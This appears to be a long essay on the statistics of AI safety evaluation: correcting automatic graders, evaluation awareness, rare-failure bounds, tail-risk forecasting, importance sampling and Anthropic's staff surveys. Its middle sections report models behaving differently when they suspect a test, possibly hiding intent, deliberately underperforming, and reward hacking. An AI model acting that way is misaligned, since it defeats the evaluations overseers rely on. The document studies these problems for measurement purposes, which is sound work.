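The estimate is free of the grader's bias, but it isn't precise. Its variance depends on how much the errors $y_i - f_i$ vary, and the grader was wrong about seven replies when only five showed the behaviour. The standard error is therefore 0.13 points, compared with 0.11 if the evaluator had ignored the grader and used only the 2,000 labels. A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader less influence:

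$$\hat{R}_\lambda = \bar{y}_S + \lambda\,(\bar{f} - \bar{f}_S).$$

Here $\bar{y}_S$ and $\bar{f}_S$ are the sample averages of the trusted labels and the grader's flags, and $\bar{f}$ is the average of the flags over all replies. The formula does not use the grader's flags when $\lambda = 0$ and is the difference estimator when $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda$ to about 0.4, the best value in this example, lowers the standard error to 0.09 points. Survey statisticians call this version the *generalised regression estimator*.

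The evaluator could use the same 2,000 labels better by checking all 500 flagged replies and a random 1,500 of the rest. This removes all uncertainty about false alarms and lowers the standard error to about 0.06 percentage points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the roughly 50 cases that the grader missed among the other 99,500 replies. A sample of 1,500 would contain fewer than one of them on average, so the usual confidence interval formula would be unreliable.

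Automatic grading saves more work when the behaviour is common. If a model flatters users in 20% of replies and the grader misgrades 5% of replies, the difference estimator matches the precision of a simple random sample with less than a third as many labels.

The difference estimator needs a new random sample of labels for each model, because pooling labels from two models can bias the comparison between them. Mozer derives this result for two groups in an experiment. When both groups share one correction, the bias in their estimated difference equals the difference between the grader's average errors in the two groups, and more labels don't reduce it. Fiedler's simulations still support using the tuned difference estimator with separate labels for each model, because it degrades more slowly than the Rogan-Gladen correction as the grader gets worse. For a comparison that could affect a release,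 the extra labels seem worthwhile.

The trusted labels must also be reliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the people labelling items could see the automatic grader's verdict, which the paper acknowledges would pull their answers towards it. For deception, experts may need to read the model's private reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. Williams and colleagues warn that future models might reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Their comparison of forecasts with later rates would not reveal such a problem, because they apply the same graders before and after release. A forecast can match the later measured rate exactly even if the grader misses half of all lies in both periods.

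### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compare it to two problems in research on people. In the Hawthorne effect, people change their behaviour because researchers are watching. Demand characteristics are clues that let participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see. In both cases the researcher records the answer correctly, but the person would have behaved differently outside the study.

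Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the model.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
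|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row measures what a model can tell when it is shown the whole transcript and asked directly. It doesn't show that the model noticed anything while answering. The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on production conversations mostly involved users trying out the model or doing schoolwork. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the same concern about research on models' internal activity, where a method that seems to detect awareness may be detecting a benchmark's format.

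The second row can miss a model's awareness of being tested if the model never mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked after the interaction, version 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for version 4.5. Yet the share of runs in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that test awareness was falling.

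To study silent awareness, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign to its answer when it believed it was in a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted the sign from the model's internal activity. In one setting, the sign appeared on 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, 14.8% of real chats from WildChat, and only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The trained model seems to have recognised exam questions as tests much more readily than it recognised safety tests, though other models may differ.

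### From recognition to changed behaviour

Recognition biases an estimate only if it changes what the model does. Suppose the test contains the same requests as real use, and recognising a test changes the chance of deception by $\delta$ on every request. If the model recognises a share $a_{\text{test}}$ of the test prompts as tests and mistakes a share $a_{\text{use}}$ of real requests for tests, then

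$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{use}} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{use}})\,\delta.$$

For example, a model might recognise 80% of test prompts, mistake 5% of real requests for tests, and deceive users two percentage points less often when it suspects a test. The bias is 0.75 × (−2), or −1.5 points, so if the true rate in real use is 3%, the test gives 1.5%. The formula contains no sample size, so this bias, like the gap between generated and real prompts, doesn't shrink as the test grows. If suspecting a test doesn't change how often the model deceives users ($\delta = 0$), the estimate is not biased by recognition, even if the model recognises every test.

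Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about the size of $\delta$. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts several of them. One group found that inserting thoughts about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Another found that such thoughts made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and a third found that they made models less likely to take covert actions.

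The direction of the effect can also vary. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separated cases in which the open model Qwen3-32B thought someone was testing its abilities from cases in which it thought someone was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. It also refused less often when the first kind of thought was inserted into its reasoning than when the second was. The experiment compares two beliefs about tests, so it doesn't show how far either moves behaviour from ordinary use. In tests of ability, a model may instead have an incentive to perform badly, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it could do so deliberately.

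Researchers also try to measure $\delta$ by altering a model's internal activity, but an intervention that removes awareness of tests may also remove some of the model's caution, which would make $\delta$ look larger than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more, which suggests that it had behaved well because it suspected a test. Feng and colleagues suppressed 5,000 neurons linked to statements about tests in the open model QwQ-32B, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. About half of that drop occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal, while the statements themselves accounted for only 4–10% of it.

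A simpler experiment is to write each request in two versions, one with the features of a test and one without, and assign them at random. The difference in behaviour measures the effect of those features, even if nobody knows what the model recognised. But the experiment covers only the features the evaluator thought to vary.

A test can change a model's replies only through the context or settings, whereas a person may answer differently just from knowing about an interview. If an evaluator reproduces a real context exactly and uses the same settings, each possible reply has the same probability as in real use. Replaying logged conversations comes close to this. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures, results from replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those from production.

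## What can a sample say about behaviour that is rare or has never been seen?

Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 conversations at random from a log, grades them without error, and finds none in which the model helped someone make a weapon. The estimated rate is zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty even though the next conversation could be the first case. An upper limit on the rate is more informative.

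### Three divided by the sample size

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss the behaviour is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100,000 draws without a case, the limit is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of samples of this size would contain at least one case.

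An upper limit of 0.003% may not be reassuring, because on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate that high would mean 3,000 cases a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million draws without a case.

The rule also needs random draws from the population the claim is about, and a grader who would notice the behaviour. If the grader catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 0.006%. Repeated replies to the same prompts help much less than new prompts. An evaluator who samples 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts also has 100,000 replies, but some prompts might elicit the behaviour every time. The chance of missing all such prompts depends only on how many prompts the evaluator samples, so the limit that allows for this is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

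Now suppose that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of 1 million contains it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs about once in 10 million conversations, which deployment simulation would probably miss. At that rate, 100 million conversations after release would contain about ten cases.

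### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures discards evidence about how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both get a refusal, although the model had a 1% chance of complying with one and a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances, called elicitation probabilities, in a four-step method to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

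1. Draw some test queries and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ and has no ceiling, so a line extended through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share $S$ of all queries that would score higher, and fit the straight line $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
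4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected after release. This gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability as $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% for the top 1 in 100 queries and 0.1% for the top 1 in 1,000. The score rises by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast extends that rate to larger numbers of queries.

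| Worst query among | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | forecast |

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three standard forms. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which $\ln S$ is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution here because of a loose analogy with how language models improve during training. That is a weak reason, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

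The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability that the model being tested would write one particular sentence containing the key fact, which takes a single pass through the model. For four Anthropic models, the researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

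When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings, 72% were. They also tested a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and depends mostly on ordinary queries. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. This advantage matters because forecasts that are too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while ones that are too high waste effort.

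The line's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points in every setting. A forecast of one in a trillion when the true probability is one in a billion would rarely change a decision.

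The method forecast the number of dangerous queries more accurately than the baseline did. Jones and colleagues chose thresholds for the elicitation probability that none of the test queries exceeded, then forecast the share of all queries above them. The typical error was a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the baseline. In a smaller test, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

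A developer should also consider many small risks together. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting instructions for a weapon, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### When the line misses the worst queries

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the queries after release come from the same distribution. This was true in their misuse experiments because the same generator produced both sets. The experiments therefore test whether a forecast holds for more queries, but not whether it holds when real prompts replace generated ones. The larger sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while a real service may handle billions of queries.

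The forecast can fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly split 2,300 prompts into 250 for the test and 2,050 for the deployment. The forecast for a small Qwen model was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test.

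Schwarzer and Niekum identify two possible causes. The scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that the deployment contains. Suppose that 1 in 20,000 requests is in a dialect in which the model always complies. A deployment of 100,000 requests would include about five of these, but a test of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any. The line will therefore usually be fitted only to other requests, and fitting it more carefully would not help because the high scores in the test contain no sign of the dialect.

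They propose training the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold on new prompts and lowered the worst-case risk. However, the largest models they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. A developer would also still need training prompts that include the rare kinds of prompt.

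### Drawing risky replies more often

*Importance sampling* draws risky cases more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Pinterest uses risk scores to do this for posts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton with introducing such methods for choosing a language model's prompts. The evaluator can also sample replies to a single prompt this way, by drawing them from a modified, less safe version of the model.

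Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability for the unsafe version, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,h(y).$$

The evaluator draws replies from the unsafe version and counts each harmful one as $P/Q$, where $P$ is the original model's probability of giving that reply and $Q$ is the unsafe version's. The evaluator can calculate both from the models' token probabilities. The average over all the replies drawn is an unbiased estimate of how often the original gives harmful replies, as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Generated prompts can't be reweighted this way, because nobody knows how often users send each one.

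In the following example, the original model gives a harmful reply 0.01% of the time.

| Reply | Original model | Unsafe version | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and direct | 0.008% | 50% | 0.00016 |
| Harmful, after a long warning | 0.002% | 0.001% | 2 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 49.999% | 0 |

If the evaluator draws 1,000 replies from the original model, there is about a 90% chance that none is harmful. A sample of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version includes about 500 direct harmful ones, which together count as 0.08 of a harmful reply. Dividing 0.08 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.008%, close to the true rate.

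The second row shows how the method can go wrong. In 99% of such tests, no harmful reply with a warning appears, and the estimate is a fifth too low. In the other 1%, such a reply usually appears once, counts as 2, and raises the estimate to about 0.21%, roughly 20 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but an evaluator who runs the test once will probably see steady results and not notice that one kind of harmful reply is missing. The unsafe version must therefore fail in the same ways as the original.

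Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built unsafe versions of five small open models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction in which this activity differed, and partly removed that direction from the activity while the model wrote. To keep the unsafe version similar to the original, they could also mix its token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with an automatic search.

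They tested this on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies with one from 10,000 ordinary replies. The estimates generally agreed, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 ordinary replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one that their automatic judge called harmful. For OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These results depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of the requests. The agreement between the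 two methods can't rule out such errors, because the same judge graded both.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the rarest failures. When the probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, the larger sample contains only one on average, and the researchers left out requests for which it contained none. The method can produce much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, but nobody can check those by ordinary sampling.

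Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok 3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. So even a very precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model will respond when users word the same request differently.

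To predict the risk on new wordings, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to a test and 70% to a simulated deployment. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries has an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ independent queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Using the test to estimate $F$ gave accurate predictions for the deployment. But the random split put rewrites of the same request in both the test and the deployment, so this was easier than predicting the risk from new requests. Unlike the fitted line, this calculation also can't predict a query riskier than the worst one in the test.

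The method needs access to a model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using the unsafe version, and periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to become harmful. Both approaches deliberately produce failures. That is usually acceptable for text that nobody will read, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that inducing severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. An agent with access to real systems is one example.

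### Kinds of failure that nobody has named

The methods so far all need a grader designed to detect a known behaviour. Before GPT-5.1, nobody had a grader for calculator hacking, because nobody had seen a model do it. An evaluator could measure the rate of every known failure exactly and still learn nothing about the chance of meeting a new kind.

Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the solution in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, $f_1$. In a sample of $n$ conversations, the chance that the next one shows a new kind is approximately

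$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If auditors read 10,000 randomly drawn conversations and find 12 kinds of failure that each appear exactly once, the next conversation has about a 0.12% chance of showing a new kind. This estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations read, so kinds that appear twice or more don't affect it.

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but that Good later forgot the justification. One way to see why the formula works is to remove one conversation from the sample and ask whether its failure would be new to someone who had read only the other 9,999. The answer is yes for 12 of the 10,000 conversations.

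The algebra is also short. Let $q_j$ be the chance that a conversation shows failure $j$. That failure appears exactly once in $n$ independent conversations with probability $nq_j(1-q_j)^{n-1}$, so

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_j q_j(1-q_j)^{n-1}.$$

Each term on the right is the chance that $n-1$ conversations all miss failure $j$ and the next one contains it. The sum is so the expected chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure after $n-1$ conversations, which is almost the same as after $n$. The auditors don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is to estimate this chance.

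If the service has a million conversations a day, about 1,200 of them will show kinds of failure that the auditors have never seen. The estimate doesn't indicate how serious those failures are. It is also imprecise, since chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 such kinds instead of 12.

The count depends on what the auditors treat as a separate kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the same estimate for a different purpose, notes that it comes out too high when paraphrases count as separate items. Suppose the 12 failures are all false claims to have completed a task, and each concerns a different task. Auditors who separated them by task would count 12 kinds that appear once, while auditors who put them in one category would count none, and their estimate would be zero. Both groupings are valid, but a developer needs categories that match its decisions.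 *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Li and colleagues address a problem with using such estimates to decide whether to release a model. An ordinary confidence limit assumes that the developer fixed the sample size in advance, but a developer who checks the estimate every day and stops once it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance.

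Their method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. A simplified version treats testing as a series of bets. To test the claim that the chance of a new kind is still at least 0.1%, a gambler starts with £1 and bets on each test that no new kind will appear. The odds are fair if the chance is exactly 0.1%, and unfavourable if it is higher. While the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the gambler does reach £20, the developer can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence.

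If the gambler stakes everything and no new kind appears, the money grows by 0.1% per test and reaches £20 after about 3,000 tests, which matches the rule of three. But the gambler would lose nearly all of it if a single new kind appeared. The full method averages over different stake sizes and starting times, so that the many discoveries early in testing don't delay the result too much. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave lower limits than a Good–Turing limit, even though the Good–Turing limit is designed to hold for only a single check.

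OpenAI has made a more limited claim about new kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit of roughly 700,000 sampled items found none. For a single behaviour and a perfect grader, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%. Their limit is higher because they allowed for up to ten new kinds and assumed only that the audit would catch any kind appearing at least ten times. This last assumption is hard to check. Its main support is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

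This limit applies to each new kind separately, while the Good–Turing estimate covers all of them together. A thousand kinds that each occur once in a million conversations would all fall below OpenAI's limit, but together they would affect 0.1% of conversations.

### When the estimate fails

The Good–Turing estimate covers only failures that the auditors can recognise. If a model writes code with a subtle security flaw and no auditor notices, that conversation counts as harmless, and the flaw adds nothing to $f_1$. The 0.12% therefore estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure that these auditors would notice. Better auditors could find 30 kinds that each appear once in the same 10,000 conversations, which would raise the estimate to 0.3% with no change in the model.

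The estimate also assumes that the next conversation comes from the same distribution as the sample, so we can't use an old log to estimate how many kinds of failure a new ability will bring. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose tasks follow a different distribution from those in deployment, but the evaluator must know how the two distributions differ. For a new ability, the test must also include tasks that use it.

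An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption that future prompts will resemble the sampled ones. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A random sample of a million prompts would probably miss it, and ordinary users would rarely send it. But an attacker can search until they find such a prompt, then send it repeatedly and post it online, where thousands of others may copy it. An attacker can also keep resending a request that usually fails. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful reply, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one. The rate of harmful replies in last month's log could therefore be correct for last month's users but far too low for this attacker.

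## What can a survey of a laboratory's own staff establish?

A laboratory can draw a probability sample of its staff because its payroll provides a sampling frame, which evaluators lack for prompts. Surveys of people who work with AI seldom use probability samples and usually report the answers of whoever agreed to reply. This matters more now that at least one developer has used a staff survey to help decide whether a model is dangerous.

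In a poll about a new office, the staff's opinion is what the company wants to know. When a laboratory asks how much faster a model makes people work, it wants a fact about the model, and the staff may be wrong about it. Let $\hat{u}$ be the average speed-up that the respondents report, $\bar{u}$ the average that the whole staff would report, and $u$ the true speed-up. Then

$$\hat{u} - u = (\hat{u} - \bar{u}) + (\bar{u} - u).$$

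The first bracket is the error from generalizing from the respondents to the whole staff. A random draw and a high response rate keep it small. The second bracket is the staff's own error, which would be just as large if every employee replied.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain abilities. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the entire job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer provided useful evidence. The company writes in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision on this threshold "rests primarily on an internal survey" of staff. It reports that none of the 16 participants believed better scaffolding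 and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Much of what is known about the survey comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had used the survey in its Risk Report and gave METR the questions and a summary of what happened afterwards. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people chose it and five gave other answers. Anthropic then sent direct messages only to those five. It concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

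Anthropic disclosed the five answers and the follow-up in the system card. It later told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the phrase "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate. An accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

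If a company follows up only with the employees who gave one answer, the follow-up can lower the count for that answer but can't raise it. Suppose 100 employees reply, 20 of them think the chance is at least 50%, and each person has a 15% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 17 of the 20 will answer correctly and 12 of the other 80 will join them by mistake, for a count of 29. If the company talks to those 29 and clears up every misunderstanding, the count falls to 17, because it still misses the three of the original 20 who misread the question. In this example the follow-up improves the estimate, from nine too high to three too low, but talking to all 100 would have given the correct count of 20.

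This assumes that the conversations only clear up misunderstandings. METR notes that employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It classed the follow-up as a minor issue.

### The limit from sixteen random draws

Suppose Anthropic had drawn its 16 respondents at random from the technical staff, all of them had replied, and none had said that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The calculation behind the rule of three would then give a 95% upper limit of 17% on the share of technical staff who believed it could. In a technical staff of 1,000, about 170 people could hold that view even though no respondent did.

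The actual answers support weaker limits. If we count the person who never directly answered as positive, the 95% upper limit is 26%. In the initial answers, five of 16 people (31%) chose something other than "unlikely", which would give a 95% interval of about 11% to 59% for the whole staff.

Non-response would widen these ranges further. Suppose that 40 people were invited and only these 16 replied, and that 40% of the whole staff would reply to such an invitation. The limit of 17% then applies only to the kind of employee who replies. If those who don't reply were twice as likely to think that the model could replace a researcher, the limit for the whole staff would be 27%. With no assumption about them, it would be 67%. It's hard to guess which way the error would go, because the heaviest users of the model might be too busy to reply or might be the most eager to talk about it.

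### METR's objections

METR also classed the small sample as a minor issue. It had more serious doubts about the answers people could give and how well they could judge the matter, and a larger sample would not have resolved those doubts.

The lowest option covered every probability from zero to just under 50%. The result would have been zero of 16 whether all 16 respondents had put the chance at 1% or at 45%, and a claim that catastrophic risk is very low depends on that difference. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

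It also doubts that people would give accurate percentages if given the option. Its own trials had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that they could judge what a model they had not used for long might do with better tools. A "<1%" box would let confident respondents express their confidence, but it would not give them better grounds for it.

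The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers too. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and its opening line said that staff's answers were a main input to that decision. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks it is reasonable to tell people a survey's purpose but recommends more neutral wording.

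The questionnaire referred to "modest" improvements in scaffolding and tools, but the Risk Report omitted that word, which made the result sound stronger. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic says some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. A respondent could consistently answer "no" for modest improvements and "yes" for powerful ones, so the answer depends on how much engineering the question allows.

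Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. METR points out that a model could greatly speed up AI development without fully automating anyone's job, for example by carrying out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other dangerous fields. METR thinks this is probably right, but says Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly.

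METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Some of the unpublished evidence Anthropic shared, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also supported this conclusion. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

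The lack of reports that a company has automated its research is better evidence than it may seem. One company might keep quiet about doing so, but it's hard to believe that every company would. This evidence is available only after a release, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi wrote "Yikes" about the use of a staff survey for this decision, but judged every other company's system worse. A mistaken survey would have had limited effect, because the threshold required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case about the risks of sabotage by the model. With the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model, so that its compliance would not depend on judgements this difficult.

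### Two surveys about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that one of 18 participants thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding.

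Anthropic followed up with respondents about Opus 4.6 but not about Mythos, so the fairer comparison is between the initial answers, which were five of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) for Mythos. The headline results, zero of 16 and five of 18, therefore aren't good evidence that staff changed their minds. The questions may not have matched exactly, and samples this small could hide a large change in either direction.

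Anthropic suspects that its numbers would have fallen again after "a clarifying dialogue". It may be right, since people who mistake a demanding threshold for an easier one will give too many positive answers. But publishing the original answers lets readers decide how much to discount them.

Anthropic gave the survey less weight in this decision. It concluded that Mythos had not reached the threshold mainly because employees had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. The official responsible for the policy made that judgement after talking to staff and watching how research was going. Anthropic admits that outsiders will find the basis for the judgement hard to assess, and says it was less confident in this conclusion than in those for earlier models.

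Anthropic published more about staff views of Mythos with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's system card, most respondents in an extended survey did not expect Mythos to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. They thought it would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks and gave it close to an even chance on ambiguous ones. Splitting the question this way is an improvement because people are more likely to agree on what counts as a week-long task than on what an entry-level researcher does.

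The result of a separate survey attracted far more attention. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos made them, compared with having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. A geometric mean multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, so equal numbers of 2× and 8× answers would average 4×. The Mythos card does not state how many people replied or how Anthropic recruited them. In a later article about its own survey, METR describes Anthropic's as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service.

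That is many more people than 16, but the people who answer a poll in a chat channel are usually those who read the channel and feel like responding. If the people most impressed by a new model are the most likely to respond, the average will be too high, for the same reason that donated conversations are an unrepresentative sample of a log. Without knowing how many people saw the poll, nobody can calculate how large that error might be.

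Sample size can matter a great deal for averages of this kind. The 16 respondents for Opus 4.6 had also estimated their productivity gains, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Leaving out one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. It would be a mistake to divide the Mythos figure by the Opus 4.6 figure and treat the result as a measure of progress, because the two figures are different kinds of average and come from groups of different sizes.

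### Four meanings of "4×"

Ryan Greenblatt examines the Mythos figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and distinguishes four things an employee might mean by a gain in productivity.

| Meaning | What the employee has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does now |
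| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, for the company to do as well |
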